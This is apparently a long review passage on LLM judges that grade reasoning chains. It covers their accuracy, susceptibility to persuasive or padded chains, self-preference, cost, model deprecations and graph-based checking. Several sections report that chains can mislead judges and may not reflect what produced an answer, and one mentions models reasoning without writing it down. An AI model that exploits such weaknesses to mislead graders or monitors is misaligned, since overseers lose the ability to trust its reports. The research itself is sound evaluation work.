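When GPT-4 can solve a problem, solving it first helps it grade someone else's reasoning. Hangfeng He and colleagues found that on GSM8K, GPT-4 overrated chains with wrong answers when simply asked for a score. Their SocREval prompt, which has GPT-4 write its own solution before grading, greatly reduced the overrating.

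How well ReasonEval's validity scores detect faulty chains depends on its base model, even though ReasonEval doesn't write a solution. Xia and colleagues trained all seven versions on the same labels. The AUC ranged from 79.5 with Llama-2-7B to 90.8 with Llemma-34B, and generally rose with the base model's own score on MATH problems. Two of the base models, WizardMath-7B-V1.0 and V1.1, are Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with extra training in solving math problems. Each gave an AUC 2.4 points higher than the model it came from, but with only 159 solutions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

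Llemma-34B was the best grader but not the best solver. Xia and colleagues attribute its grading performance to its size and its extra training on mathematical text. Skill in mathematics didn't help models detect redundant steps. They suggest this may be because the models' developers cared more about correct solutions than efficient ones.

### Is checking easier than solving?

A judge may be able to check a solution that it couldn't have found. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Hao and colleagues make a similar argument for AutoRace. AutoRace caught the error in the arithmetic chain that SocREval had passed, because its criteria directed GPT-4 to the calculations. GPT-4 was the judge both times, so in this one example it was evidently able to find the mistake when it checked the steps instead of relying on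 its own faulty solution.

Some mistakes are also easier to catch than others. A grader can confirm that 20 + 15 = 35 without reading the question, but it has to understand the trip to see that 35 miles isn't the distance between the stops. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) argue in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that a model too weak to tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably, because it would have to check many steps and notice subtle errors of logic and fact.

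In some of their April 2026 experiments, weak judges graded a stronger model. Each judge saw a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning chain, and reported whether it was certain that the answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22 of 500 GSM8K problems wrong. When shown the chains, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 19 of the 22 wrong answers, GPT-4o accepted 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 6. This fits Hard2Verify, where GPT-4.1 rejected only about a fifth of the faulty proofs by newer models.

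But a good solver isn't always a good judge. In another test, the judges saw 70 wrong answers that Qwen3-8B had given to MATH problems, along with the chains. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 61 of them and GPT-4o accepted 6, although DeepSeek-V3.1 is generally better at math. The judges had to reply without writing out any reasoning, which may have kept DeepSeek-V3.1 from using its mathematical ability. Judges that reason at length have done much better in other tests, so these figures probably understate how well the same models can judge.

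### Does the grader share the solver's mistakes?

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 problems wrong, and the judge would also get 200 wrong working alone. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will go wrong on about 40 of the 200 problems the model failed. If they fail on the same problems, it will go wrong on all 200. The judge's own accuracy is 80% in both cases, so you can't tell from its accuracy alone how useful it will be as a grader.

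A judge can be too lenient with a related model because it makes the same mistake or because it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, which researchers call self-preference. The arithmetic chain that SocREval passed is an example of a shared mistake. Using a judge from another company doesn't always prevent such errors, since the judge here was OpenAI's GPT-4 and the chain came from Google's PaLM 2.

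The three judges in C2-Faith missed largely different steps, but this is only limited evidence that models' mistakes are fairly independent, because the errors were planted. A judge is less likely to share a planted error than one that a similar model made while trying to solve the problem.

ReasonEval's main test offers a rough check on natural errors. The solutions came from the Abel and WizardMath families, and Xia and colleagues built three of their graders on models from the same families. If shared mistakes were a serious problem, those three should have done badly. Their AUCs were 81.9, 86.2 and 87.5, compared with 79.5 for the grader based on Llama-2-7B and 85.1 for the one based on Mistral-7B. These scores show no visible harm from shared mistakes, although the three graders' better mathematical knowledge may have hidden it.

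Tu and colleagues tested self-judgment more directly by having Qwen3 models answer factual questions and then immediately judge their own answers. They also had each model judge the same kind of answer and chain presented as another model's work.

| Model | Own answers accepted, judged immediately | Own answers accepted, judged as if from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% |
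| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% |

Whether an answer was presented as the model's own or as external work made little difference to the model's verdict. The three models also accepted each other's answers at similar rates. For example, each accepted between 82.8% and 83.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers when they were presented as external work. This is evidence that the models don't favor their own answers, but they may still make the same mistakes because they belong to the same family.

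*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites a study that found self-preference, in which LLM judges favoured models from their own family. But a preference for LLM-written text isn't always a bias. In the paper's own first experiments, judges often chose an LLM's summary over one from an older system, and in many cases the LLM's summary was better.

A fair test of self-preference in grading reasoning chains would have people label chains from two models and then have each model grade both sets. A model that favors its own chains would miss more errors in them than the other model did. Hangfeng He and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 could grade its own reasoning, because they had human labels only for chains from GPT-3. AutoRace's high scores for GPT-4 turbo on StrategyQA are hard to interpret for the same reason.

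### Does the grader respond to logic or presentation?

ROSCOE's similarity scores depend on wording, so Llama's false step about Henry's trip can score well because it resembles the question. LLM judges can do more than compare words, but a persuasive chain can still mislead them. Tu and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table, calculated from their published results, shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted.

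| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B: answer only | With chain | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: answer only | With chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's chains misled the two small judges but helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 find errors. DeepSeek-V3.1's chains misled every judge. When GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, seeing the chains reduced its agreement with the answer key from 88.0% to 51.6%, barely better than the 46.4% that a judge would get by accepting every answer.

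A wrong chain can be persuasive because its later steps are consistent with an early mistake. Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's video for "21 Guns" was. It placed the song on the wrong album, gave a plausible story about a fan with a connection to the band, and named the wrong person. These claims are consistent with each other, so a judge that lacks the correct answer has little basis for rejecting them.

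Some answer keys for factual questions are debatable. One key gives 1957 as the year Toyota arrived in the United States, while Qwen3-8B considered both 1957 and 1958 and answered 1958. A judge could reasonably accept that answer after reading the chain. But debatable keys can hardly explain why GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 70 percentage points.

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 94% of its own wrong answers, but comparison with other judges suggests that most of this leniency isn't self-preference. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 70 percentage points more lenient with its own chains than with Qwen3-8B's, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also more lenient with DeepSeek-V3.1's chains, by 59 and 56 points. Self-preference might account for the extra 11 to 14 points, and the persuasiveness of the chains is enough to explain the rest.

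To separate presentation from content, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit around the Sun, into Qwen3-8B's chains without changing the answer or the rest of the chain.

| Judge | Answers accepted: original chain | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
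| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Changing one of the four facts at the start to a false one lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate further, from 18.4% to 13.4%, but this drop was much smaller than the one the interruption caused. The irrelevant remarks have no bearing on whether the answer is right, though a judge might sensibly trust a writer less after reading them. Their position shouldn't matter either, but it made a large difference to Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o.

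These judges decided whether an answer was right, not whether each step was. A judge prompted to assess one step at a time, as in CaSE, might be harder to sway, but Tu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Can a judge's explanation be trusted?

AutoRace's written explanations make its verdicts easier to review, but a judge can produce a good explanation for a verdict it reached for a bad reason. Tapwal and colleagues studied this in May 2026 by having five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries of the same document. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same meaning, written by one LLM, so the right verdict was a tie.

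The researchers then changed things that shouldn't affect the verdict. They labelled one summary as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older system, swapped the labels, padded one summary with repetition, or made its tone more confident. They compared three prompts:

- **Plain verdict:** the judge picks a summary and briefly explains why.
- **Criteria:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
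- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, and then scores the summaries using only those notes.

The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Prompt | Equal summaries called a tie | Shift towards the padded summary | Shift towards the confident summary | Verdict changed after swapped labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | About 0% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | 76–85% |
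| Criteria | 71–84% | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 5–22% |

With the plain prompt, the judges almost never recognised a tie, and most of their verdicts changed when the researchers corrected the labels. Their explanations often followed the irrelevant change too. When the researchers made one summary sound more confident, 48% to 67% of the explanations under the plain prompt matched that cue, for example by treating confidence as precision. This fell to 18% to 26% when the judge had to collect evidence first. These percentages are approximate because they come from an automatic text comparison.

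The result for the criteria prompt matters for AutoRace, which also gives its judge a list of criteria. The criteria in that prompt helped the judges recognise ties but made them more susceptible to padding and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive style. AutoRace's list for GSM8K is mostly about calculations, units and understanding the question, so it should be less vulnerable, but it also includes a clear and concise final answer, which is partly a matter of presentation.

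Asking for the evidence before the verdict is a sensible precaution for a judge of reasoning chains. For example, the judge could quote the sentence in the question that contradicts Henry's 35 miles before it marks the step. Tapwal and colleagues studied small models judging summaries, though, which is very different from GPT-4 grading mathematics, and they report no confidence intervals. Irrelevant influences can also more easily sway a choice between two equally good summaries than a judgment of whether a step is right or wrong.

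### Do the steps show what produced the answer?

A grader may judge every step correctly without revealing how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested in September 2026 whether LLMs can tell from the text which steps affected the outcome. They measure a step's importance by its advantage:

advantage = P(final answer, continuing after the step) − P(final answer, continuing from just before it)

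The final answer here is the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong. Du and colleagues estimated the two probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point in the chain and counting how often it reached that answer again.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This step did not change the probability of reaching a correct answer. Later, the model wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, because it led the model to find a wrong sign. The two remarks look almost equally important on the page.

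Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its longer "thinking" mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Harder problems had more of them, and almost every solution to the AIME competition problems had at least one.

Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then rated the importance of each step. Du and colleagues scored the ratings by PR-AUC, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the labels are estimates from a limited number of continuations. The best judge scored about a ninth of a perfect judge's score on the main test problems and about a sixth on problems from another competition.

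Training the models specifically for the task helped, mainly on chains with wrong answers. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those chains in the main test, about half the ceiling, but at most 0.10 on chains with right answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important in the right-answer chains, only 8% to 16% were consequential.

Wrong-answer chains may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, so it is easy to guess. The experiment also used fairly small models, so a stronger judge might do better. But the larger trained models did little better than the smallest one, which suggests the text may not contain enough information.

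ReasonEval's redundancy score and CaSE's relevance score can therefore show only whether a step is useful in the written solution, not whether the model needed that step to reach its answer.

A chain may have little influence on the answer it appears to justify. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the writer was in the wrong in 100 descriptions of personal conflicts, all cases where most people thought so. Adding a hint that the writer was not in the wrong raised the share of responses giving that answer from 37% to 95%. The share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A reader could find the written argument reasonable without realising that the hint had largely settled the answer.

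Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better text prediction and some changes in model design improve models' ability to do this.

None of this affects validity. A sound proof remains sound even if its author guessed the result first and found the argument later. Conversely, a step can be essential to an argument and have no measured importance. Suppose a model always solves Henry's problem. It will reach 25 whether it continues from before or after the line 60 − 15 = 45, so that line has an advantage of zero. The written solution still needs the line, because otherwise 45 has no explanation.

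For the same reason, a low advantage doesn't show that the model could have answered without reasoning. Du and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B was likely to succeed from the first step onwards in 24% of responses without thinking mode and 61% with it. They conclude that with thinking mode, the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to respond. But the continuations they counted also contain reasoning, so the model may have been able to reliably work out the answer as it wrote.

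A valid chain is therefore enough for a teacher who wants a correct explanation of Henry's trip. But a developer who wants to know why the model answered 25, or whether it would respond the same way without a hint, needs evidence beyond the text of the chain, such as Du and colleagues' repeated continuations.

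## What does it cost to depend on a company's model as grader?

ROSCOE and ReasonEval run on the user's own computers. Anyone who uses AutoRace or CaSE with a company's model, such as GPT-4 or GPT-4o, pays for every verdict. They also can't get more verdicts from that model if the company stops offering it, which is a bigger problem for most researchers than the bill.

### The price of a verdict

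Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Hao and colleagues published how many of each GPT-4 used per question, on average, under five grading methods, and what they cost. Their figures work out to $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

The table scales their results for word-sorting problems to 1,000 questions. The last two columns apply current prices to the same token counts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model.

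| Method | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | 1,000 questions in 2024 | With Claude Fable 5.2 | With GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (trace) | 2,265 | 1 | $23 | $18 | $0.23 |
| AutoRace | 1,382 | 435 | $27 | $28 | $0.36 |
| SocREval | 1,686 | 427 | $30 | $31 | $0.38 |
| Direct (step) | 17,517 | 12 | $176 | $141 | $1.76 |
| CoT (step) | 26,839 | 5,504 | $434 | $435 | $5.44 |

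CoT (step), in which the judge reasons in writing about each step, cost 16 times as much as AutoRace and was less accurate on average. The difference was smaller on StrategyQA, where grading 1,000 questions cost $44 with CoT (step) and $14 with AutoRace. StrategyQA's chains are shorter. Direct (step), which answers yes or no for each step, wrote an average of 4 tokens per question on StrategyQA and 12 on word sorting, so the chains probably had about 4 and 12 steps.

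Anthropic's best public model now costs about as much per token as GPT-4 did in 2024, while running AutoRace with GPT-6 Luna costs about a seventy-fifth as much. OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so Luna isn't obviously a worse judge than the GPT-4 of 2024.

The figures in the last two columns are probably too low, because current models often reason at length before they answer, and companies charge for that reasoning as output. GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If it wrote 5,000 tokens about each chain instead of 435, AutoRace would cost $53 per 1,000 questions, about twice the 2024 bill.

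### Why step-by-step grading costs more

A judge that grades one step at a time has to read the earlier steps again for each new one. Suppose that the prompt and the question together take *P* tokens, that each step takes *L* tokens, and that the chain has *N* steps. The request for step *k* contains the prompt, the question, the *k* − 1 earlier steps and step *k* itself, which makes *P* + *kL* tokens. The requests for all the steps add up to

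*N* × *P* + *L* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *N* × *P* + *L* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2

CaSE asks about each quality separately, so with *A* qualities the total is

input tokens = *A* × [*N* × *P* + *L* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2]

A judge that reads the whole chain once for each quality needs only *A* × (*P* + *N* × *L*) input tokens. The table compares the two methods for relevance and coherence (*A* = 2), with *P* = 300 and *L* = 50. The costs cover only input, at GPT-6 Sol's price.

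| | Ten steps | A hundred steps | Cost of 1,000 hundred-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per quality | 1,600 tokens | 10,600 tokens | $21 |
| One request per step and quality | 11,500 tokens | 565,000 tokens | $1,130 |

Step-by-step grading needs about 7 times as much input with ten steps and 53 times as much with a hundred, because the second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred steps of 50 tokens each is a realistic length, since the AIME 2025 solutions that Li and colleagues scored with ReasonEval averaged slightly more than 5,000 tokens.

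ReasonEval avoids the extra cost because it reads the chain only once and produces a score at the end of each step.

Prompt caching can lower the cost of CaSE. The company stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. In CaSE, the request for step 8 can begin with everything in the request for step 7 if the prompt puts the instructions first and the new step last.

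OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists typical terms. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth. In the hundred-step example, each quality then involves storing 5,300 tokens and reading back 277,200:

2 × (1.25 × 5,300 + 0.1 × 277,200) = 68,690

Step-by-step grading with caching therefore costs the same as 68,690 ordinary tokens, 88% less than without caching but still more than six times the cost of whole-chain grading. Claude Fable 5.2's discount is larger, since reading stored text costs a fortieth of the normal price. If storing text still costs 1.25 times the normal price, as in Anthropic's older price list, step-by-step grading with that model would cost less than three times as much as whole-chain grading.

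Caching doesn't help with short chains if the prompts are below the minimum length. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5, and the first four requests in the example are shorter than that. Caching also doesn't lower the price of output. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens before each of its 200 verdicts on a hundred-step chain, the output alone would cost $2 with GPT-6 Sol, more than the $1.13 for uncached input.

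Users who can wait pay less. OpenAI halves GPT-6 Astra's prices for batched requests, and its *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% to 40% on newer models for requests that can take hours. Anthropic lets users combine its batch and caching discounts, but a tester who submits all the steps at once can't be sure that the earlier text will be cached in time.

Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a July 2026 cut in the input price of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens.

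Longer chains can use up these savings, especially with step-by-step grading. After a 13-fold fall in price, the money once needed to grade a 100-step chain with CaSE would cover a chain of about 375 steps. With whole-chain grading, the money once needed for 100 steps would cover about 1,370.

None of these sums is large compared with the cost of human graders. Hard2Verify's annotators spent an average of over two and a half hours on each solution. The cost of using a company's model matters mainly to people who grade millions of chains, for example to filter training data.

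### Can anyone still use the same judge?

Hao and colleagues generated the reasoning chains with Llama-2-70B, which anyone can download, so that other researchers could reproduce their comparison of reasoning methods. But they graded the chains with a model they call only "GPT-4", and OpenAI sold several models under that name. The prices in their cost table match those of GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so the judge was probably one of its versions, but they don't say which.

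Knowing the version would no longer be enough to repeat the grading. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down some versions of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the rest, including GPT-4 Turbo, to shut down on 23 October. Many other models used as judges in published tests have also been shut down or soon will be. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

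| Judge | Where researchers tested it | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | ProcessBench | 27 October 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Weir and colleagues' error lists | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-4 (last versions) | AutoRace, SocREval | 23 October 2026 |
| o4-mini | C2-Faith, Hard2Verify | 23 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tu and colleagues' tests of persuasive chains | 30 November 2026 |
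| GPT-5 | Hard2Verify | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (last versions) | CaSE, ProcessBench | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | C2-Faith, Hard2Verify | 14 January 2027 |

Mittal and Arike released C2-Faith in March 2026. Only one of its three judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, will still be available by mid-January 2027. Its developer published the model for download.

Do and colleagues identify their strongest judge only as "GPT-4o", a name that covers at least three dated versions. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the last two in January. That is three months' notice, although the company's stated minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. A researcher could easily lose access to a judge between submitting a paper and receiving the reviews.

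Researchers may still be able to use some models after a company retires them. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies when it retires them. It has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available on request. None of this guarantees that a reader can repeat a given experiment.

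A company can also withdraw the tools that developers use with the model. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which developers used to run and grade tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Developers who trained their own version of an OpenAI model as a grader lose it when OpenAI shuts down the base model.

### When the judge changes without warning

Anthropic's interface returns an error when someone requests a retired model. This is inconvenient, but safer for a measurement than silently replacing the model. Make, a platform for automating office tasks, describes such a replacement in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. Users who had chosen a retired GPT-4 version might still see its name in the menu, but GPT-4.1 would process their requests.

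Changing the grader can greatly change the pass rate for the same solutions. Hard2Verify contains 42 sound solutions and 158 faulty ones, so the true pass rate is 21%. By the published rates, GPT-4.1 passed about 167 of the 200 (84%) and GPT-5 about 46 (23%). GPT-5's figure is much more accurate, but someone who didn't know that the grader had switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would conclude that the model under test had become far worse.

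These two models are a generation apart, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how much verdicts change between two dated versions of the same model. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch, and this precaution applies to both kinds of change. For a grader, those requests should include chains with human labels, to show whether the new grader is more accurate or only stricter.

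A request can also reach a different model from the one the user chose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If safeguards react to certain subjects, chains on those subjects are more likely to get the weaker judge. Suppose 20% of the chains in both mathematics and chemistry are faulty, and the usual judge catches 80% of the faulty ones. If the safeguards redirect all the chemistry chains to a judge that catches only 50%, and neither judge raises false alarms, the tester will find errors in 16% of the mathematics chains and 10% of the chemistry chains. The tested model will seem to reason better about chemistry only because a weaker judge graded that subject.

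Content filters prevent some models from grading certain material. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini as judges because filters blocked so many requests. The test material included deliberately harmful text, so such blocking should be rare with school mathematics but could affect reasoning chains about chemistry or computer security.

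### The same judge on another day

Even an unchanged judge can give a different verdict when it grades the same text again. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is, and researchers usually set it to 0 to make results repeatable. Biskupski and Kleber set it to 0 for 12 models with three prompts each, and ran every combination five times on 534 texts. The judges had to decide, for example, whether an answer was harmful or whether it was factually correct.

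Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every combination. Small models were often more consistent than large ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. At the lowest figure, about 45 of 1,000 verdicts would differ between two runs. Many of these changes cancel out in an average. If each were equally likely to go either way, the number of passes would typically change by about seven, or 0.7 percentage points.

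That is small, but so are some of the differences researchers report. CaSE, for example, improved GPT-4o's macro-F1 by no more than 0.02. Repeated runs would show whether a gain of that size exceeds the judge's own variation. Biskupski and Kleber's judges also had easier tasks than grading a long proof, where a judge that writes thousands of tokens has more chances to reason differently from one run to the next.

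Researchers can no longer set the temperature for some models. Anthropic's newest interface, from October 2026, doesn't accept the setting, and its older interfaces reject any value except the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. The only way to measure how much these judges' grades vary is to have them grade some of the chains several times.

### Sending chains to a company

A hospital that grades reasoning about patients, or a company that grades work on unreleased products, has to consider whether it may send the text to the model's provider. That depends on the contract, especially on how long the provider keeps requests and whether it can train on them. People who maintain secret test questions have a similar worry, because questions that leak into training data are no longer a reliable test.

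Customers can sometimes pay for more control. OpenAI charges 10% extra to process requests to its newer models in a region the customer chooses. Biskupski and Kleber recommend models that run on the user's own hardware when data protection matters.

Terms of use can also restrict what customers do with a judge's output. Anyone who plans to train a model on the verdicts, or on data the judge selected, should check the terms first.

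### Are open models good enough?

The main alternative is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Its developer may stop supporting it, but nobody can stop people from running their copies. Xia and colleagues objected to GPT-4 as a grader because of its cost and lack of transparency, and published their best version of ReasonEval so others could repeat their measurements. That version also outperformed GPT-4 on MR-MATH.

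In CaSE's tests of prompted judges, GPT-4o's average macro-F1 was only 0.005 to 0.007 higher than that of the open model Qwen2.5-72B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For correctness alone, the two were level on MRa-GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-72B was slightly ahead on MRa-MATH. The small Qwen2.5-7B was clearly worse, so the result doesn't extend to models that run on an ordinary laptop.

Biskupski and Kleber found much the same with other material. GPT-4o was their best judge, with an F1 of 0.96, but several open models with at least 32 billion parameters came close, as did Qwen2.5-14B. They also tested five small models trained specifically as judges or safety filters. All five did worse on average than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, because they did poorly on criteria they hadn't been trained on. ReasonEval doesn't have to follow new criteria, but it can grade only validity and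 redundancy.

Evidence that proprietary models grade hard problems better is mixed. On Hard2Verify's step labels, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5's success rates on correct and wrong steps average about 86. But on the newer AdvancedMathBench, the balanced accuracy calculated from the published rates is 76.1% for GPT-5.5, 74.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer publishes its models' weights, and only 67.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. A proprietary judge may be the best available for a particular task, but proprietary models don't always grade better than open ones.

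Someone who runs an open-weights model can also read the probabilities it gives to "correct" and "incorrect" and choose a cutoff that suits the task. Companies don't always provide these probabilities for their models, and without them users can't adjust the cutoff.

Running a large model takes equipment and skill, though. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Qwen2.5-72B's weights take up 144 gigabytes, too much for a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Users can compress the weights to fit, but this can change the model's verdicts. They can also rent access from a hosting company, which removes the need for their own hardware but again raises questions about confidentiality and which version is running.

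For a team that grades a few thousand chains a month, a company's model is usually the sensible choice. It needs no setup, and with a cheap model the bill may be only a few dollars. Repeatability also matters less to a developer who wants to find current bugs than to a researcher who compares models over several years. The researcher could use the strongest proprietary judge for the main results and have an open model grade the same chains. If both judges rank the models in the same order, readers can at least reproduce the open model's grades once the proprietary judge is no longer available.

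### What a paper should report

Hao and colleagues published their grading prompt, the full list of criteria for GSM8K and the number of tokens each method used. With the exact version of GPT-4 as well, a reader could have repeated the GSM8K grading until OpenAI shut the model down. For grades that others can repeat, or at least check, a paper should give:

- the model's full name with its date, for example "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because a company can redirect a short name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer version;
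- the company or host that ran the model, the version of its interface and the dates of the requests;
- the complete prompt, including any criteria that a model wrote, since GPT-4 might write a different list the next time;
- the temperature if there was one, the reasoning effort and the limit on output length;
- the rule for dividing chains into steps, and whether the judge saw the later steps or the correct answer;
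- the number of runs, how much the results varied between them, and how the researchers combined the verdicts;
- the number of refusals, unreadable replies and requests that another model answered, and how the researchers counted them;
- the number of input and output tokens, which stay meaningful after prices change;
- for an open model, the exact files, any compression of the weights and the software that ran it.

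Once the judge is no longer available, the chains and the judge's reply to each one are more useful than any of these details. With them, a reader can recalculate every score, check doubtful verdicts by hand and give the same chains to a newer judge. If the paper also includes human labels for a sample of the chains, the reader can estimate how often each judge misses errors or raises false alarms, and use that to tell whether a change in the scores comes from the new judge.

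## Can a judge's verdict be checked by something other than another judge?

A second LLM judge can check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Some researchers therefore ask the language model a narrower question and leave the rest of the verdict to a fixed procedure, such as a graph search, a calculator or a proof checker. The reliability of the result then depends on which parts the model still judges.

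### A graph of small inferences

In July 2026, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, described a method that never asks a model whether a step is right. It asks only whether one piece of text follows from another, which is the task of the NLI models in ROSCOE. The method has five stages:

1. It splits the reasoning chain into segments at punctuation marks. The question and any documents supplied with it form the first segment.
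2. For each later segment, it considers every earlier segment, and every pair of earlier segments, as possible premises.
3. An LLM reads only the premises and the conclusion, and labels the link between them. "Entailment" means that the conclusion follows directly, "implied" that the premises make it plausible, "neutral" that they say too little, and "contradiction" that both can't be true.
4. Fixed rules discard the neutral links. They keep an "implied" link only if its nearest premise is at most two segments back.
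5. A search works backwards from each segment. A segment counts as supported if at least one of its sets of premises holds up, and a set holds up only if every segment in it has support that leads back to the question.

A segment with no usable links is an "orphan", and one with links that never lead all the way back to the question is "unsupported". The method flags both, along with any segment that contradicts its premises.

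Suppose the LLM decides that step 1 of Llama's chain, which puts Henry's stops 35 miles apart, doesn't follow from the question. The search then flags step 1, and also step 2 if that step follows only from the question and step 1 together. If the LLM wrongly decides that step 1 does follow, both steps pass. The method could still flag step 3, because the question and step 1 together contradict an answer of 25.

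The search itself needs no judgement, but the LLM has to label many links. A chain of eight segments has up to 120 links and a chain of a hundred has up to 171,700, so the method is practical only for short chains unless it skips most of the candidates. The method also doesn't check facts against any outside source.

### Doctors' labels

To test the method outside mathematics, Kohli and colleagues built UroReason from 40 real cases in paediatric urology. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recommended the next clinical step in each case and explained its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of that reasoning, marking 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, which meant vague, incomplete or only partly true. The researchers combined the incorrect and uncertain segments into a group of 145 "problematic" ones, because a half-true statement can also mislead a doctor.

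LLM judges that graded the segments directly passed most of the problematic ones. Kohli and colleagues put the judges' specificity, the share of problematic segments they flagged, between 0.04 and 0.41. At those rates, a judge passes between 86 and 139 of the 145 problematic segments. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than the stated range, at 0.43, and passed 82.

The researchers then used four open models both as direct judges and as labellers for the graph. All figures are percentages.

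| Model | Problematic segments passed: direct judge | With the graph | Sound segments flagged: direct judge | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.3 | 35.9 | 5.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.7 | 41.4 | 2.5 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 77.2 | 39.3 | 1.2 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.9 | 49.0 | 4.4 | 40.6 |

The graph caught far more of the problematic segments but also flagged over 40% of the sound ones. Kohli and colleagues summarise the results with the harmonic mean of the success rates on sound and problematic segments, which rose from 0.08–0.37 to 0.55–0.58. The new scores are only slightly above the 0.50 that a coin toss would get. The harmonic mean is low when either rate is low, so a grader that passed 95% of segments at random would score only about 0.10.

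A grader that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however lenient it is. The next table shows balanced accuracy for UroReason and for a sample of 100 solutions from Hard2Verify, calculated from the published success rates.

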